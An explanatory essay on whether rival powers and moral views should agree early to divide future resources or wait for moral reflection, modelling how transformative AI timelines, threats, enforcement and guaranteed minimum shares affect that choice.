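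If future resources remain in collective ownership, people could trade only their influence over how society uses them. Most democracies forbid the sale of votes, but American voters can agree to support each other's preferred candidates, and legislators routinely trade votes. Forethought guesses that the law would also allow exchanges that depend on an uncertain outcome, though it knows of no precedent.

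The value of k for a private deal could therefore vary greatly with the deal's form. A bet staked in present wealth might be quite safe, while a promise of half of one's future galaxies might rest on little more than goodwill.

### Waiting for better contracts

The technology that makes early agreements risky might later make agreements much more reliable. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligence could enable "iron-clad contracts", which would let parties trade without trusting each other. If k′ is close to 1 and k is one half, the parties can wait for both moral answers and better contracts even if the closing probability is as high as 61 percent.

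The usual reply is that the stronger party will by then have no reason to sign. An iron-clad contract protects people once they have agreed, but it gives the winner no motive to agree. This objection affects h rather than k′. An analyst who counts the winner's possible refusal as closure of the window and also lowers k′ for it has counted the same danger twice.

The decision then depends on whether reliable contracts become possible before a clear winner emerges. Contracts could come first if verifying an agreement requires less advanced systems than taking over the world, or if two powers remain roughly equal throughout. This is less likely if one country achieves both breakthroughs at once. Tomasik points out that compromises are much harder to maintain if one faction already controls everything.

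If the parties to an early agreement commit to adopting better enforcement as soon as it exists, the weaker methods available at signing need to work only until then. At a closing probability of 40 percent and a 20 percent chance of learning, the parties should sign if their agreement is at least 77 percent as reliable as a later one. A risk of breach of about 5 percent a year for five years would just meet this standard, provided that reliable enforcement then took over. The stronger party would still have to allow the change, so the parties would need to install the new system before either became strong enough to refuse it.

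### Threats and races to commit first

Tools that make promises credible can also make threats credible. Muthoo quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's example of union officials who stir up their members before wage talks so that the officials can no longer accept less than $2 an hour. The company may give in, because the officials would lose their jobs if they backed down. But if two governments commit themselves to incompatible demands like this, and both have too much to lose by backing down, they may fail to agree at all.

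AI could make it impossible, rather than just difficult, to back out of a commitment. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. Such an agent will give in to a credible threat even if its rival made the threat only to exploit the agent. The rival therefore gains by committing first, and each side has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully. Pre-emption between firms works similarly, but a firm that invests too early loses only money.

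If both sides commit to threats before seeing what the other has done, they can end up bound to carry them out. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* describes this outcome but disputes that agents are really under pressure to commit quickly. A mandatory delay before any commitment took effect would help, since each side could see the other's commitment and revoke its own, though the delay might create new races.

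Threats can do far more harm than the loss of a share of resources. Forethought warns that if bad outcomes count for more than good ones, carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value even if it used only a small fraction of resources. Parties with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose much of what they own to extortion.

A division guarantees resources to several parties who could threaten one another, whereas a single winner has nobody left to extort. In the running example, suppose that a carried-out threat would be as bad as complete success would be good, at −100. A 12 percent chance of this would lower the value of an even split from 70.7 to 50, the same as the fallback. If the threat were ten times as bad, a chance of about 2 percent would have the same effect. Later divisions carry the same danger, so it lowers W as well as D. Whether it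 favours waiting depends on whether people will know more about preventing threats by then.

Some research aims to make threats less destructive without changing who gets what. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two powers could negotiate exactly as before but agree that if the talks failed, they would accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They would not first have to agree on what division is fair. But the loser of the simulation would still have to honour the result, so this too requires a promise that both sides can enforce.

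## Estimating how fast the window is closing

The parties know from the break-even rule how high the closing probability must be before they should sign, but they still have to estimate it. Past cases offer little help, because no window of this kind has ever closed. It is easier to estimate two separate chances and multiply them:

h = (chance that transformative AI arrives during the reflection) × (chance that its arrival ends the possibility of a division).

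*Transformative AI* here means AI that can do nearly all expert work better than people can.

In the running example, suppose ten years of reflection have a 20 percent chance of settling the moral question, so the parties should sign if h is above about 22 percent. Suppose also that transformative AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within those ten years. If its arrival has a one-in-three chance of closing the window, h is 17 percent and the parties should wait. If it has a two-in-three chance, h is 33 percent and they should sign. Two people can agree about when AI will arrive and still give opposite advice. With a 50 percent chance of arrival, the parties should sign if the chance of closure given arrival is above about 44 percent. If arrival is 90 percent likely, that threshold falls to about 24 percent.

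This estimate leaves out closures unrelated to AI, such as an ordinary war of conquest, so an analyst would have to add them. As before, the estimate should exclude disasters that would also destroy a signed division.

### When transformative AI might arrive

Much of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve for each AI model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving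 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) extends the chart to much longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That makes some of the early growth less impressive, though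 for tasks longer than half an hour the relation between length and difficulty is close to what METR assumed.

A more serious doubt is whether success on tests carries over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from test scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam thinks tests tend to use clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them.

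But AI already appears to be speeding up at least one company's research. METR examined the AI developer Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI has built an automated "research intern" that can handle well-defined tasks of a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of researchers' output.

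The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, expects faster progress than most. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In the group's scenario *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments do nothing decisive. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were more cautious in August 2025, putting the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77 percent.

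On this evidence, a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years looks like a low estimate, and 90 percent is defensible. The dispute is then about what would happen after it arrives.

### Whether its arrival would close the window

METR's findings are much stronger evidence about when AI will automate research than about how suddenly power would shift. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the two questions. More capable models add to the total research effort, which produces still more capable models. If this loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed supply of computing power, resulting in an intelligence explosion. Progress has already doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, which is evidence against the strictest theories of a computing bottleneck. A shortage could still appear later, and Davidson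 calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

The stronger the loop, the more progress a given lead represents. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If progress becomes twice as fast, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old speed, and if it becomes twenty times as fast, the same lead equals ten years. Close competition today is therefore weak evidence that power will stay dispersed if progress accelerates sharply, but good evidence if it does not.

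MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that an intelligence explosion would probably leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all others, even if no small group seized control. That would close the window for a division between the United States and China. But the window could stay open for value systems that all have supporters inside the winning alliance, as long as the alliance remained a democracy. An estimate of how likely the window is to close therefore has to specify who the parties are.

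A leader may also lose its lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. They rightly regard this as a danger, but theft would also keep the two powers closer together.

The window could close well before anyone's power is permanent. MacAskill describes *lock-in escape velocity*, in which a government secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty more. He also notes that launching probes to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy might take only as much energy as the sun emits in minutes or hours. If star systems are easier to defend than to capture, whoever arrives first could keep them indefinitely.

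Easy defence could also protect a balance of power. If two sides each settled half of the reachable universe and neither could dislodge the other, the fallback would be an even split. It would be worth 70.7, the same as a negotiated one, so the parties would lose nothing by failing to agree.

Some of MacAskill's other mechanisms make waiting less valuable without closing the window. People may become able to edit their own beliefs, so zealots could make themselves unable to doubt their religion. A generation that can design its successors could give them its own moral opinions. Both would leave fewer people able to learn from further reflection, which lowers W.

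MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. A one-in-three chance that events settle everything and a two-in-three chance that they settle nothing could produce this fall, but so could a modest narrowing of possibilities that was certain to happen, without any takeover. The estimate is therefore not equivalent to the one-in-three chance of closure in the example. It also covers a whole century and does not assume that transformative AI arrives. A binding division would itself reduce the variance, so part of the estimated fall may come from agreements that succeed.

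A takeover might not last. Empires and ideologies have always fallen eventually, rulers who keep the ability to adapt may outcompete those who give it up, and settlements many light years apart may drift away from their founders' values. MacAskill replies that history could still settle, as a roulette ball does after moving unpredictably. Rulers have lost control because they died, could not choose their successors' values, or failed to foresee a new technology, and advanced AI could remove each cause.

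If a takeover had a 50 percent chance of collapsing in time for others to divide what remained, the closing probability in the example would fall from 33 percent to 17 percent. But anyone who expects a takeover to collapse because nothing can be made to last should expect a signed division to collapse too, so the chance of collapse is a weaker reason to wait than it appears.

### Whether anyone can hold the window open

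The parties could also try to lower the hazard rate. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

The AI Futures Project measured it differently. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the resulting median delay in dangerous capabilities is only 2 to 3 days in the group's model, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low. The delay is short because the company's other research continues in the meantime. A *waiting period*, during which a company may not use a new model to develop the next one, does more because it interrupts the feedback loop. Anthropic is trying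 a 14-day waiting period. Lifland expects that applying it throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests requiring by law, would postpone that automation by three and a half to five months.

These delays are short compared with the time moral philosophy needs. If the chance of finding an answer is 2.2 percent a year, as in the running example, an extra five months adds less than a 1 percent chance of finding one. A few months would help more if the parties had already decided to sign and needed time to finish the treaty.

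The AI Futures Project recommends a ten-year delay, slowing development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. If the window were sure to stay open throughout, reflection would have a 20 percent chance of success at no risk, which is worth 5.9 in the running example. The plan could also make closure less likely once superintelligence arrived, since according to Axios' *First look* (2026) it would spread power across more companies and countries. One reader of the project's announcement objects that it assumes politicians will soon see AI as the project does. The reader also asks why a government that did see it that way would leave the companies in private hands. A state takeover could slow the race but also concentrate power.

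People disagree about how to get a long delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies need to slow down, but that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so a sufficient slowdown would probably have to include both countries. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that the American government could already, with almost no preparation, order its own companies to slow down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that countries jointly halt dangerous advances until development can proceed safely.

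A slowdown by the leader alone also changes who is likely to win. If it brings the odds closer to even, an equal division becomes easier to agree on, but if it lets a rival take the lead, the roles are reversed. A joint slowdown avoids this problem, but each side would have to verify what the other was doing with its most advanced AI. Two powers that could do this would already have much of what they need to enforce a division. Later agreements would then be more reliable and the window would close more slowly, both of which favour waiting.

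### What the United States and China discussed

The two governments met twice in the autumn of 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that at the Washington summit in September they agreed on a channel for AI safety and on using the term "super intelligence". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes a more modest result, in which they would continue a dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. The US Trade Representative said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments".

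In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into what it meant. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

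None of the reported outcomes covers how the two countries would share power or resources if one pulled far ahead, or limits how fast either may develop AI. An incident channel could still be useful because it might keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Such a mistake is one way the window could close, though not the main one.

Other policies work against a division. The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remains unresolved. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Those controls are compatible with coordinating to prevent accidents but conflict with seeking an equal division, since a country with a longer lead has less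 reason to accept one.

### If AI speeds up both reflection and the race

AI may also help people answer moral questions, which would raise the arrival rate μ, and the decision depends on the ratio of the hazard rate λ to μ. We can use Lifland and colleagues' forecast to estimate how much help would be needed. Suppose that AI able to automate all white-collar work has a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, and that its arrival has a one-in-three chance of closing the window at once. The hazard rate until then is between about 11 and 21 percent a year. If answers arrive at 2.2 percent a year, the parties should sign immediately, because the hazard rate is above the 3.2 percent threshold for signing. Waiting would be justified only if AI raised the arrival rate of answers to at least 8 percent a year at the lower hazard rate, or 15 percent at the higher one, which is roughly four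 to seven times the assumed rate.

The latest tests suggest that AI is speeding up the race before it speeds up moral philosophy. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Developers have made models good at coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them. A computer can check much of the work of building stronger AI, but not moral philosophy.

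This evidence is about present models, and the gap could close quickly. Scoring arguments is also only one part of reflection, and a model that does it poorly could still find a factual error in a moral dispute or explain an unfamiliar view. But someone who expects AI to speed up reflection as much as it speeds up the race is predicting a change from current test results.

### Deciding when nobody knows the hazard rate

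An estimate of h needs only an average over the possibilities, but informed people may have no agreed basis even for that. This is often called *deep uncertainty*, and the AI Futures Project's record illustrates it. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their earlier scenario, AI 2027. By April, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, barely changed the forecasts. Less than three months later, METR's assessment implied that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of that had been less than 4 percent.

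Forecasters' revisions are large enough to reverse the advice to the parties, so a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. The table shows h for several combinations of the two chances.

| Chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years | One-in-six chance of closure | One in three | One in two | Two in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| 70% | 12% | 23% | 35% | 47% |
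| 90% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% |

If reflection has a 20 percent chance of success, the parties should wait whenever h is below 22 percent. That means waiting throughout the one-in-six column and signing throughout the last two columns. The date of arrival changes the decision only in the one-in-three column. If reflection is certain to succeed, they should wait in every case except the bottom right cell, where h is just above the 59 percent threshold. For many people, then, thinking harder about how power would shift, or about whether reflection would work, is a more useful next step than refining their AI timelines.

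When some values of h in the estimated range favour signing and others favour waiting, the parties can compare how much they could lose by choosing wrongly. Suppose they know only that h is between 8 and 60 percent and that reflection has a 20 percent chance of success. Signing leaves them 3.6 worse off than waiting if h is 8 percent, while waiting leaves them 10.1 worse off than signing if h is 60 percent. *Minimax regret*, the rule of choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the alternative, therefore favours signing. If reflection is certain to succeed, signing could leave them 25.1 worse off and waiting at most 0.7, so the rule favours waiting.

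Under Rawls's maximin rule, they would sign in both cases, because the worst result of waiting is slightly below 70.7 even when reflection is certain to succeed. Giving up a possible gain of 25.1 to avoid a possible loss of 0.7 is hard to defend. Minimax regret is more reasonable here, but it depends entirely on the ends of the range, so an analyst can change the result by including a far-fetched extreme.

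The parties can also watch for signs that the hazard rate is rising. A longer time horizon for AI models is evidence that arrival is near, but it is weak evidence that the window is closing. Better signs of closure would be progress that accelerates without more computing power, or a lead that grows from months to years. Progress on judging philosophical arguments would be a sign that reflection was catching up.

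Companies can hide many of these signs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A rival government may know no more than the public, and the leader has little reason to announce that its lead has become decisive.

Suppose that h is equally likely to be 8 or 60 percent, and reflection has a 20 percent chance of success. Without more information, the parties should sign now, which is worth 70.7. If they could soon learn the correct figure from reliable evidence, they could wait if h is 8 percent and sign if it is 60 percent, which is worth about 72.5 on average. Waiting for the evidence is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the window closes first is less than about 8 percent.

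## Partial, temporary and conditional commitments

So far the parties have had to choose between dividing everything now and leaving everything open. They could also divide only some of the resources, sign for a limited period, or agree in advance on conditions that would change the terms.

### A guaranteed minimum for each view

In this reference's running example, suppose the parties guarantee each moral view 10 percent of all resources and leave the other 80 percent open. Reflection has a 20 percent chance of settling the question. If it does, the correct view gets its own 10 percent and the open 80 percent, which is worth 100 × √0.9, or 94.9. Otherwise the parties divide everything evenly, which is worth 70.7. As long as the window stays open, the plan is therefore worth

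0.2 × 94.9 + 0.8 × 70.7 = 75.5.

If the window closes first, the winner of the race for power takes the open 80 percent. The correct view ends up with either 90 or 10 percent of resources, with equal probability, which is worth

0.5 × 94.9 + 0.5 × 31.6 = 63.2.

Full deferral is worth 76.6 if the window stays open and 50 if it closes. The guarantee is worth about 1.0 less in the first case and 13.2 more in the second, so it is better than full deferral once the closing probability h exceeds about 7 percent. An even split now is worth 70.7 in both cases and becomes better than the guarantee only when h exceeds about 39 percent.

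The guarantee gives up so little value because of diminishing returns. For a correct view that loses the race, the first 10 percent of resources raises the value of the outcome from zero to 31.6. A mistaken view also keeps 10 percent if reflection succeeds, but that last 10 percent would have added only 5.1 to the outcome, and reflection has only a one-in-five chance of success.

The parties can also choose the size of the guarantee. If each view is sure of a share g, the plan is worth

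(1 − h) × [20√(1 − g) + 56.6] + 50h × [√g + √(1 − g)],

which is highest when √(g/(1 − g)) = 5h/(2 + 3h).

| Closing probability (h) | Leave everything open | Guarantee each view 10% | Divide evenly now | Best guarantee for each view | Value with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.2 | 74.9 | 70.7 | 1% | 75.4 |
| 10% | 73.9 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 5% | 74.4 |
| 22% | 70.7 | 72.8 | 70.7 | 15% | 72.9 |
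| 40% | 65.9 | 70.6 | 70.7 | 28% | 71.7 |
| 60% | 60.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 | 38% | 71.0 |

At 22 percent, where the parties were indifferent between signing and waiting, a guarantee is better than both. In this example, leaving everything open is best only if the window is certain to stay open, and an even split is best only if it is certain to close. This is partly because the square root rises infinitely steeply at zero, which makes even a very small guarantee look worthwhile against a tiny risk. With a curve that is less steep near zero, the parties should ignore very small risks.

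A guarantee can also reverse the decision when answers and closure could come in any year. With a hazard rate of 5 percent a year for closure and an arrival rate of 2.2 percent for answers, waiting with nothing settled is worth about 65, and the parties should sign an even split instead. If they first guarantee each view 22 percent, waiting is worth about 74 and becomes the better choice.

For a linear view, either no guarantee or a full one is always at least as good as a partial one. A 10 percent guarantee lowers the value of waiting from 60 to 58 and leaves the fallback at 50, so it has no benefit. If the winner might waste the resources, a guarantee does protect a linear view, but the guarantee's value then rises or falls in proportion to its size, so this still holds.

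### Binding the winner

The figure of 63.2 depends on the winner handing over a tenth of everything when nobody can force it to. If the winner keeps everything, the guarantee is worth nothing in the one case it was meant for. If there is an even chance that the winner complies, the closing probability must exceed about 13 percent, rather than 7 percent, for the guarantee to be worthwhile.

A small promise still faces the general problems of enforcement, but it is easier to keep than a large one because a party gains less by breaking it. A party that is certain to win would keep a promise to give up a tenth of all resources if breaking it would destroy more than a tenth of them. For an even split, breaking the promise would have to destroy more than half.

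A guarantee also remains possible for longer than an even split, so powers that have missed the chance to share equally may still have time to insure one another against losing everything. In the running example, a leader will accept an even split until its chance of winning passes 71 percent, a mutual guarantee of 10 percent until about 86 percent, and a guarantee of 1 percent until about 95 percent. In Forethought's model of the United States and China, a 10 percent guarantee raises the limit from 92 to about 98 percent.

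### Agreements that end

Forethought suggests that an initial deal could cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years and commit the parties to negotiate over the rest near the end of that period. This would limit the damage if a country's values changed, or if its leaders signed on the advice of AI systems they did not fully understand. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought thinks this arguably made the treaty possible.

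MacAskill makes a broader case for temporary commitments in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), because AGI could make agreements binding forever. He proposes that every major new law or institution should lapse after a set time unless people reauthorise it. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". MacAskill thinks the case is strongest where people do not yet have the wisdom to decide well, such as on the use of space resources.

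His main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, opened negotiations on permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

MacAskill also suggests measuring a law's term in "subjective" time, so that it would end after a certain amount of computation. A period of 20 calendar years might suit a satellite network, but if AI compressed decades of progress into a few years, one side could be unbeatable long before the review. A limit based on computation would arrive sooner if progress sped up. Each side would need to verify how much computation the other had used, which is difficult if either can hide data centres.

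### What happens when the term runs out

A temporary agreement can lose what an early agreement was meant to secure. Forethought points out that if one party is more powerful when the parties renegotiate, the new terms will reflect its power. This matters especially for galaxies, because nearly all of their value would come after any plausible first agreement expired.

Suppose that two equally strong parties in the running example agree to share evenly for ten years, and that by the end one of them has a 90 percent chance of winning a race for power. Nash's bargaining formula then gives the weaker party about 8 percent of resources. An onlooker who gives the two views equal credence would value this division at 62.3, compared with 70.7 for a permanent even split and 50 for a race. The temporary agreement therefore preserves about 60 percent of the gain from sharing permanently instead of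 racing. If the stronger party's chance is 99 percent, the division is worth 54.1 and the agreement preserves only a fifth of the gain.

The approaching deadline may itself destabilize the deal. In the 90 percent case, the stronger party receives a share it values at 95.7 and the weaker party one it values at 28.9, so each has a powerful motive to be the stronger one when the deal expires. Forethought worries that both would compete for advantage before then, and that the deal might then unravel. If each expects the other to cheat in the final year, each gains by cheating the year before. Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis found a milder version of this rush among gas companies, which drilled many of their wells just before their leases ran out.

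The blogger Scott Alexander cites arms control as a warning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The START treaties and their successor, New START, lasted for decades, but New START was suspended in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine and expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Alexander concludes that the parties to an AI agreement should get what they want from it within a decade or two. These cases are weaker evidence about expiry dates, since New START broke down three years before it expired and a permanent treaty might have broken down in the same quarrel.

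The reply to this objection is that a permanent agreement may not be available. If a temporary agreement is worth 62.3 even when power shifts to 90–10, it is better than holding out for a permanent even split unless the chance of getting that split is above about six in ten. The Antarctic and Intelsat agreements support this reply, because temporary or reviewable terms seem to have brought in countries that might otherwise have stayed out. But neither Antarctica nor Intelsat's satellites were likely to let one member overpower the others before the terms were reviewed.

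When the parties could sign either a temporary or a permanent agreement, the choice depends on how likely their relative strength is to change. If a temporary agreement holds for its full term and reflection has its usual 20 percent chance of success, renegotiation is worth 76.6 when the parties are still equally strong. It is worth 62.3 if one party by then has a 90 percent chance of winning and ignores whatever they have learned. The temporary agreement is better than a permanent even split if the chance of such a shift is below 41 percent. If the shift would instead give one party a 99 percent chance of winning, its probability must be below 26 percent.

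The objection is therefore decisive in a fast or secret race for power, but weak if the agreement keeps the parties equal in power, for instance by limiting how fast each can grow. Its force also depends on what happens when the parties cannot agree on new terms. If the old terms lapse, the stronger side can refuse to renew them. If the old terms continue until everyone accepts a change, the stronger side would have to break the agreement openly, but any party that benefits from those terms could block a change that moral reflection had justified.

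The parties could also make the guarantee permanent and the rest temporary. If 10 percent were reserved for each view, the loser of a race before renegotiation would keep a share worth 31.6, and the winner could get no more than 94.9. Each side would still want to win, but would have about a third less at stake than in a race for everything.

### Agreements that begin or change on a condition

An agreement can also be written to take effect only if a specified event occurs. MacAskill suggests that limits on claiming resources in space could apply once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. A new space treaty could include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance, because hardly anyone involved expects rapid settlement soon.

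Such limits require giving up almost nothing today and keep the distant resources undivided. They fail if the trigger comes too late or if nobody can agree that it has occurred. The size of the space economy is fairly easy to observe, but the start of an intelligence explosion might be visible only inside one company. Current policy also conflicts with such limits. Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, reports that a White House proclamation of November 3 invited Americans to explore and develop the solar system and stay there permanently.

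Other conditions could change a division already in force. In the running example, the parties could sign an even split today, with a clause that gives everything to one view if an AI model they both trust concludes that view is correct. On paper, this is worth 76.6, as much as waiting, if the window would have stayed open, and the parties still have their even split if it would have closed.

A party strong enough to take over could also capture the judge and obtain a verdict in its own favour. At a closing probability of 40 percent, the clause gains 3.5 from learning but loses up to 8.3 if a winner can always capture the judge. It is worth including only if the chance of capture is below about 42 percent. People certain of their own view might also refuse to sign, because they would see the clause only as a way to lose their half.

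Forethought proposes voiding conditions for a different purpose, to rescue people from deals that were unwise when they made them. Courts already release people from contracts that were signed under duress or by mistake, or that are unconscionably one-sided, but not from contracts that merely reflect bad judgement. Forethought thinks judges, with help from AI, could apply much broader grounds to deals about the future. The parties could also agree to cancel their deal if a specified future AI model assesses it as poorly conceived.

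Any such rule has to distinguish mistakes from bad luck. Every bet has a loser, and some insurance turns out to be unnecessary. Whoever lost out can usually find a flaw in the original reasoning. If judges accept that argument too readily, nobody will be able to rely on a deal, but if they hardly ever accept it, the rule will protect almost nobody. Voluntary clauses also fail to protect the people who most need them, so Forethought considers making such clauses compulsory, especially for promises of future income.

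### Limits on who can pledge and how much

Societies do not let even willing children take on debts or marry, because children may not understand what they are giving up. Forethought considers adults who sign away galaxies to be in a similar position. It suggests, among other things, a demanding test of whether a person understands a deal before entering it. Agreeing on what to test would be difficult, since people still dispute how much understanding to require for organ donation or euthanasia, where the consequences are far more familiar. A test could also reserve the best bets for people who can afford the best preparation.

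A simpler option is a cap, and Forethought describes two versions. One limits how much of the future anyone can own, and the other limits how much of their own claim each person can trade away. Under the second version, if nobody can stake more than 10 percent of their claim, even someone who trades foolishly keeps 90 percent. If a claim's value to its owner grows with the square root of its size, losing the other tenth reduces that value by only about 5 percent. The cap works only if somebody keeps a record of all pledges, since ten separate pledges of 10 percent would commit the whole claim.

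How much a cap reduces the gains from a deal depends on the deal's purpose. If two equal powers could each promise the other no more than a tenth of what they won, they could still agree on the guaranteed minimum calculated above. This would raise the value of the fallback by 13.2, which is 64 percent of the gain from a full even split. A cap reduces the gains from moral bets much more. In the earlier bet on a moral theory, Ava raised her expected impact from 545 to about 1,040. With a 10 percent cap, she would get only a tenth of that improvement, reaching about 594, because each unit she gains is worth as much to her as the last.

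Forethought would gradually allow the most robust kinds of deal. It considers bets made with present wealth relatively safe, and large pledges of future income or political influence riskier. It also suggests that deals could settle who owns the resources but leave open how the owners will use them.

### Shares that people can sell

An equal division can become very unequal if the holders sell. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for an equal share of national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and with no experience of shares, sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. According to Forethought, a small number of insiders ended up with extreme wealth.

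A similar dispute has arisen over *AI 2040*, the scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, space is divided late, after the powers have kept one another in check for years. Alexander says the superintelligent AIs first solve whatever philosophical problems they can, then help governments plan the settlement of the stars. The project moved the auction of galaxies from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find the subject too strange.

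In the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the project's announcement of the scenario, one reader describes the arrangement as giving everyone a ticket to a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. People who care little about their ticket can sell it. Critics object that buyers would pay with fortunes they happened to own when AI overtook human labour, so the inequality of one decade would last as long as the stars. People who expected this would also have a strong reason to get rich beforehand by any means available, including opposing safety measures that slowed them down.

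The reader doubts that most people would sell, or that Earth would have enough money to buy more than a small minority of the tickets. The Russian case suggests otherwise, since a flood of sellers can lower the price instead of preventing the sales. But one cause of the Russian sales, the need for money to buy food, would be missing. By Alexander's account, every citizen in the scenario receives a dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year in 2035. The other cause, sellers' unfamiliarity with what they owned, could be much worse for galaxies than for factories. Good advice and a waiting period before the first sale would help with that.

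A complete ban on sales would block mutually beneficial trade between people with ordinary wants and those who value every additional galaxy as much as the last. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that the usual case for markets will largely hold even after transformative AI and the settlement of space, because markets would still gather information and allocate goods efficiently. Sales can also correct a division that turns out to be a mistake. If, after the parties have signed, further reflection shows that one view is right, its supporters could buy resources from people who care little about their shares. Banning sales would therefore make the original division harder to correct and raise the irreversibility premium.

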